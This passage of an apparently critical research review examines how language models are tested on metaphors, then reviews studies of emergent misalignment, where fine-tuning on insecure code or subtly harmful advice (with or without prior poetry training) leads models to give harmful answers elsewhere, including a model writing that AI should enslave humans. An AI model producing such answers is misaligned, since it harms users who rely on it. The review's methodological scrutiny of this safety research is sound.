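| IMPLI | 77 | 27 |
| FLUTE | 13 | 11 |
| Fig-QA | 193 | 91 |
| Meta4XNLI | 35 | 24 |

The losses on FLUTE and Meta4XNLI could easily be due to chance, according to McNemar's test, while the other three are unlikely to be. But rewriting changed the metaphor, the overlap and the length together, so we can't tell from the study which change caused those three losses. Rewording sentences without metaphors to the same extent would have helped to separate the effects.

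It also isn't clear that overlap works as a shortcut here. If Qwen tended to answer "follows" for similar sentences, like the older models that Stowe and colleagues tested, lower overlap would make it answer "doesn't follow" more often. But in two of the errors that the researchers blame on lower overlap, Qwen wrongly answered "follows". For example, it correctly answered that "And they felt it rising, rising" doesn't imply "And they felt the carpet rising, rising". After Command R+ turned the first sentence into one about "the sensation of something increasing in height", Qwen answered "follows". Only "it" and "the carpet" differ in the original pair, so the mismatch is easy to see. Near-identical pairs may be easier whichever answer is right. Separate accuracy scores for the two answers would settle this, but the paper gives only totals.

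The smaller models provide the best evidence that metaphor does matter. On Fig-QA, whose metaphors are unusual, all four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters did better on the rewrites, even though these were longer and had less overlap. Gemma 3 (4B) rose from 70.9% to 78.2% and Llama 3 (8B) from 76.2% to 81.6%, while the three large models fell by 2 to 5 points. Command R+ had in effect interpreted the metaphors for the small models, which helped them more than the lost overlap hurt them. Sentence length also seems to be a weak cue on Fig-QA. *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language* found a correlation of only −0.15 between phrase length and a correct answer.

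The study shows that large models score several points too high on Figurative-NLI and IMPLI because the two sentences in each pair are so alike. It also shows that these models score no lower on everyday metaphors than on literal paraphrases. It doesn't show that they fail to understand metaphors.

### Prompting against older training

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri also report that prompted models beat older fine-tuned ones on every dataset except Fig-QA, where Llama 3.3 (70B) reached 89.5% and the fine-tuned RoBERTa had scored 90.3%. But only the Fig-QA and Meta4XNLI baselines were trained on the dataset they were tested on. The other three were trained on ordinary NLI, so beating them doesn't show that prompting works better than training on metaphors. The two Fig-QA scores also come from different sets of questions.

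The effect of the prompt is more useful for judging training studies. Llama 3 (8B) averaged 61.0% on the five original datasets when the prompt gave one solved example of each answer, and 81.5% when a longer prompt also explained the steps of the task. The researchers call the longer version chain-of-thought prompting, but they limited every reply to five tokens, so the model could not write out any reasoning. Its scores on the literal rewrites rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 79.6%. A training study that measured its baseline with the shorter prompt could therefore report a gain of about 20 points that came only from making the task clear.

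### What three probes add

In *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for cues in the models' behaviour instead of in the datasets. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and concluded that strong results may come from a mix of word associations and rules of thumb.

Their clearest result concerns grammar. They asked the models to detect metaphors in sentences such as "The council appealed by case stated", then replaced the metaphorical word with a related word of the wrong part of speech, as in "The council complainant by case stated". Accuracy rose in all seven models, from 28.7% to 46.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 34.7% to 43.7% for GPT-4. Every sentence in this test contains a metaphor, so accuracy here is how often the model answers "metaphor". The models apparently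 give that answer more often when a sentence sounds wrong. But only about 1,300 of the 2,900 sentences had a suitable replacement word, so the two scores cover different sets of sentences, which may explain part of the rise.

To test word associations, Ye and colleagues had the models list 20 substitutes for a word, once with its sentence and once without. A word scored 1 if the two lists shared any entry. Otherwise, its score was the similarity of the closest pair. Average scores ranged from 65% to 82%, and even for the more novel metaphors, more than half of DeepSeek-R1's words scored 1. These results suggest that models have ready-made substitutes for many metaphorical words, which fits what is known about how they store idioms. But two lists of 20 can easily share a word, and the researchers warn that the overlap doesn't prove that models ignore context.

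The remaining probe measures whether a model's interpretation of a Fig-QA metaphor keeps to the intended property. An embedding model represents each sentence as a point in space. The researchers drew a plane through three points and measured how far the interpretation lay from it, which identifies answers that drift to another subject. For "The monks had the honor of a lawyer", one model wrote that the monks had the privilege of legal representation, which lies far from the plane. A graduate student rated a sample of interpretations, and those close to the plane averaged 1.96 out of 2, while distant ones averaged 0.84.

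But two of the three points are the human interpretations of the two metaphors in a pair, which have opposite meanings, such as "very honorable" and "not honorable". A model's interpretation could therefore lie on the plane even if it were the opposite of the correct one.

The same paper reports scores of 46% to 52% on a multiple-choice version of Fig-QA and describes them as near chance, but chance is 25% with four options. GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 all scored between 50.8% and 50.9%. These scores are strangely close for models of such different strength, and strangely low given that large models get more than 80% on Fig-QA in the study by Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri. An error in the answer key may be the cause. If the key marked the same reading as correct for both metaphors in a pair, even a perfect model would score only 50%.

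### Checks for a training study

A training study needs to rule out surface cues in both its test items and its training. *Psychologically-informed chain-of-thought prompts for metaphor understanding in large language models* (2022) is a good model, although it changed only the prompt. It compared worked examples that explained each metaphor with examples that gave no explanation, examples with true statements that explained nothing, and examples that named the two things being compared but not the property they share. It also tested a prompt with the answer options but no metaphor. The equivalents in a training study would be control training on true statements that explain nothing and a baseline given only the answer options.

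The table shows which checks the main text of four training studies reports.

| Check | Fig-QA | IMPLI | FLUTE | Arabic poetry study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only baseline | 50% by design | No | No | No |
| Same phrases used literally | No | Yes | No | No |
| Control training on other data | No | No | Yes, with 50 times as much data | Yes, in a different format |

Attia and colleagues shuffled the answer options. They also left the wrong ones out of the training data, so the models couldn't learn what wrong options look like. But GPT-4.1 wrote the wrong explanations in the collection their idioms come from, and machine-written text may have a recognizable style. Training the models to write explanations of poems might make them better at telling right explanations from wrong ones by their style. Testing the models on the explanations without the idioms, before and after training,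 would show whether this happened.

An answer-only baseline is most informative when researchers also use it to sort the test items. Suppose a test has 200 items and the answer-only model gets 130 right. On the other 70, the wording of the answers is misleading or unhelpful. Now suppose training raises the full model's score from 140 to 160. If the 20 extra correct answers are all among the 130, the model may only have learned the cue. If most are among the 70, the cue can't explain the gain.

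## What else does training on metaphor-rich text change?

Training on poems made one Arabic model slightly worse at idioms, and figurative training can also change things that idiom tests don't measure. Training on idioms improved two small models' translations of ordinary sentences. More worryingly, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) report in *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* that a model trained on poems gave far more harmful answers after later training on bad advice. They didn't measure understanding, but their method of hiding the metaphors in training data could help researchers who do.

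### Harm that spreads from one subject to others

Emergent misalignment happens when a model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one subject starts giving harmful answers in others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o never did. For example, the fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humans.

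Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Nor did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class, so the code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model picks up the apparent intention behind the answers. The 20% is probably an overestimate, because the researchers picked the questions for their interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

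Training on bad advice can have the same effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used three collections of plausible but subtly harmful advice on medicine, law and security. After training on one of them, four open models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17% to 35% of the time. Copies trained on good advice in the same subjects did so less than 1% of the time.

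### Poems first, then bad advice

Hu and colleagues worked with the same three collections. They suspected that metaphors help harm spread by linking one subject to another. For example, "bypass" originally described going around a physical obstacle. If a model learns from bad medical advice to "bypass" a safeguard, it may apply the same idea to a question about computer security.

To test this, they further pretrained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on 42,700 ordinary poems, then fine-tuned it on the harmful medical advice for 10 epochs (passes through the data). They fine-tuned a second copy on only the medical advice. They repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using harmful legal advice for two epochs.

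Both pairs of models then answered questions about the other subjects and questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A Qwen3 model graded each answer on a five-level scale of harm, and the researchers counted the top two levels as misaligned. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

| Model | Test | Bad advice only | Poems, then bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 13.5 | 45.0 |
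| Qwen3-32B | Security | 24.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Legal | 23.8 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek (8B) | TruthfulQA | 34.5 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek (8B) | Security | 7.0 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek (8B) | Medical | 24.4 | 33.8 |

With at least 300 questions per test, the differences for Qwen are much too large to come from the choice of questions. But they could come partly from random variation between training runs, because Hu and colleagues report no repeat runs. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code twice each, three became significantly misaligned in one run but not the other.

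The bigger problem is that the copies without poems had no further pretraining. Any large dose of raw text, poetic or not, might weaken the behaviour that a chatbot's developers trained into it. Other research doesn't settle how likely this is. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5%, while in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) further training on harmless questions left misalignment roughly unchanged. A third copy of Qwen, trained on the same amount of ordinary prose before the bad advice, would have shown whether the poetry itself mattered. Testing the poetry-trained model before it saw any bad advice would also have shown whether the poems did harm by themselves.

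The poems may also simply have made the model learn faster. Without poems, the share of Qwen's answers to security questions that were misaligned rose from 2.3% after one epoch of training on bad advice to 11.4% after five and 24.5% after ten. Hu and colleagues say that poetry "accelerates" the spread of misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment tends to appear late in training, after a model has learned 93% of the task on average, so two copies that learn at different speeds can show very different amounts of misalignment at the same epoch. A fairer comparison would stop each copy when it gave equally harmful medical advice, but Hu and colleagues report results only for other subjects and TruthfulQA, not for medical advice.

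### Hiding the metaphors

Hu and colleagues ran two experiments to check whether the metaphors themselves were responsible. In the first, they masked the metaphors in the poems, so that the model saw the rest of each poem without them. They did this only for the DeepSeek model:

| Test | No poems (%) | Poems with metaphors masked (%) | Full poems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 7.0 | 12.9 | 16.4 |
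| Medical | 24.4 | 28.5 | 33.8 |

The masked poems still produced about 60% of the increase on security questions and 45% on medical ones. So roughly half of the effect came from something other than the masked words, perhaps other features of poetry, metaphors that escaped the masking, or the extra pretraining itself. The gap between masked and full poems is 3.5 points on security questions and 5.3 on medical ones, which could be chance if these tests were about as large as Qwen's. Hu and colleagues also didn't train a copy on poems with random words masked, so some of the gap could come from the damage masking does to a text.

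The second experiment did include that control. Qwen3-32B identified 49,772 metaphors in 19,000 harmful medical answers. Hu and colleagues masked these metaphors in one version of the answers and the same number of random tokens in another. They then fine-tuned models on each version, for 20 epochs with Qwen and 10 with DeepSeek. The table shows the percentages of misaligned answers.

| Model | Test | Random tokens masked | Metaphors masked |
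|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Security | 47.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Legal | 28.0 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 18.3 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek (8B) | Security | 37.0 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek (8B) | Legal | 47.0 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek (8B) | TruthfulQA | 50.8 | 46.0 |

The 18-point difference on security questions is the best evidence in the paper that metaphors matter, and Qwen's 9-point difference on legal questions is also unlikely to be chance. The other four differences are in the same direction, but each is small enough to be noise. The paper also gives 47.1%, the random-masking control's score, as the result of 20 epochs on the medical data, without mentioning masking. Either random masking made no difference to the score, or the researchers reused the control's score and we don't know what the model would have scored after training on the unmasked data.

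### Are the masked words really metaphors?

The masking relies on Qwen3-32B to find the metaphors. On a standard test, only 49% of the words it marked were metaphors according to human annotators, and it found only 45% of the actual metaphors. Hu and colleagues reasonably argue that missed metaphors make their measured effect too small. But the false positives are a more serious problem, because perhaps half of what they masked wasn't metaphorical.

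Random tokens include many commas and words like "the", whereas a metaphor detector mostly marks verbs, nouns and adjectives. Masking the detected words therefore removes more of the advice than masking random tokens does. A model that never sees the word "bypass" learns less about evading safeguards, whether or not the word is a metaphor. The control should have masked literal words of the same kind, such as a literal verb for each metaphorical verb.

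Changing only the form of the training data can also have a large effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), changing the format of the prompts but not their content altered how much misalignment the training caused. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers made the lengths similar.

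This is a reason to be cautious about another of Hu and colleagues' results, that good advice repairs a misaligned model less well when the metaphors in the advice are masked. With 10 examples of good advice, 24.5% of the answers were in the worst category when metaphors were masked, compared with 16.5% when random tokens were masked, a difference of 16 answers out of 200. The difference was four answers with 50 examples and three with 100.

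### Can the grader be trusted?

Qwen3 was the model being trained, the metaphor detector and the grader, which is a weakness if it has blind spots that affect all three roles. To check the grader, the researchers rated 100 responses from each of the two masking conditions themselves. They judged 66 responses harmful when random tokens had been masked and 37 when metaphors had been masked, compared with the grader's 54 and 42. The larger difference in the human ratings makes the masking result more credible. The researchers don't report whether they knew which model had written each response.

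The poetry comparison has no such check, though it needs one more. The grader's scale runs from "insignificant" to "critical" harm and has no category for nonsense, which a model trained on thousands of poems might well produce. Vetter and colleagues scored coherence separately when they fine-tuned models on human-written web pages about topics such as villains and domination. Up to 83% of the answers became incoherent, but no more than 4.6% were coherent and misaligned. Training on questions and answers that a language model made from the same pages produced up to 11% misaligned answers, mostly without the incoherence. So dark or literary human writing doesn't seem to be enough to make a model harmful, though Hu and colleagues claim only that poems make later bad advice more damaging.

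Nobody seems to have repeated the poetry experiment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite it as a known trigger of misalignment but didn't test it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark published in November 2026, would work well for a replication because it compares each model with a matched copy trained on harmless data and scores eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately. Models with the same overall rate can be misaligned in quite different ways, so a single harm score can't show whether poetry changes the kind of harm or only the amount.

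### Other side effects of literary training

Training on literary text can change a model's style even on unrelated subjects. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful advice in several styles, including verse and Shakespearean English, and fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on each version. The models used their training style, to varying degrees, when answering questions on other subjects. Because the advice is the same in every version, the experiment comes close to testing Hu and colleagues' idea. But the main results average over all the styles, so they don't show whether harm spreads further when the advice is in verse.

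Training on literature can also make a model reproduce text it memorized in pretraining. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, using only Haruki Murakami's novels. The models then reproduced long stretches of books by more than 30 other authors, and the longest word-for-word passage was over 460 words. Matching passages covered about half of a book on average, but most were only five to nine words long, and the researchers pooled 100 attempts at each excerpt to get that figure.

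The controls in that study are better than those in the poetry experiment. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels had about the same effect as training on Murakami's, but training on machine-written stories in the same format had very little effect. That rules out the task itself as the cause, and suggests that the novels reactivated something the models had stored. Training on figurative language may also reactivate what models have stored when it raises scores on idioms that weren't in the training data.

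People struggle to predict such effects by reading the training data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, gave machine-learning researchers ordinary-looking datasets and asked them which behaviour each one would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time.

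### Masking in studies of understanding

Studies of understanding could use poems with their metaphors masked as a control. These poems would differ from the originals only in the masked words, so they could be a much closer control than the grammar questions that Attia and colleagues used.

Such a study would need three copies of a model, one trained on intact poems, one on poems with the metaphors masked, and one on poems with an equal number of similar literal words masked. Suppose the copies' scores on an idiom test rise by 7, 2 and 6 points, respectively. The metaphors would then account for about 4 points, the difference between the two masked versions, and the rest would come from the other words or from the effect of training on any text. The researchers would also have to mask the explanations that Attia and colleagues supplied with each poem, because these state what the metaphors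 mean.

Replacing each metaphor with a literal paraphrase might work better than masking it, because the text would stay readable and keep most of its meaning. Rakshit and Flanigan did this with their test sentences, but not with training data. Idioms would be easier to start with, since researchers can find them with a list of known phrases and have people check which uses are figurative, instead of relying on a detector that is wrong half the time.
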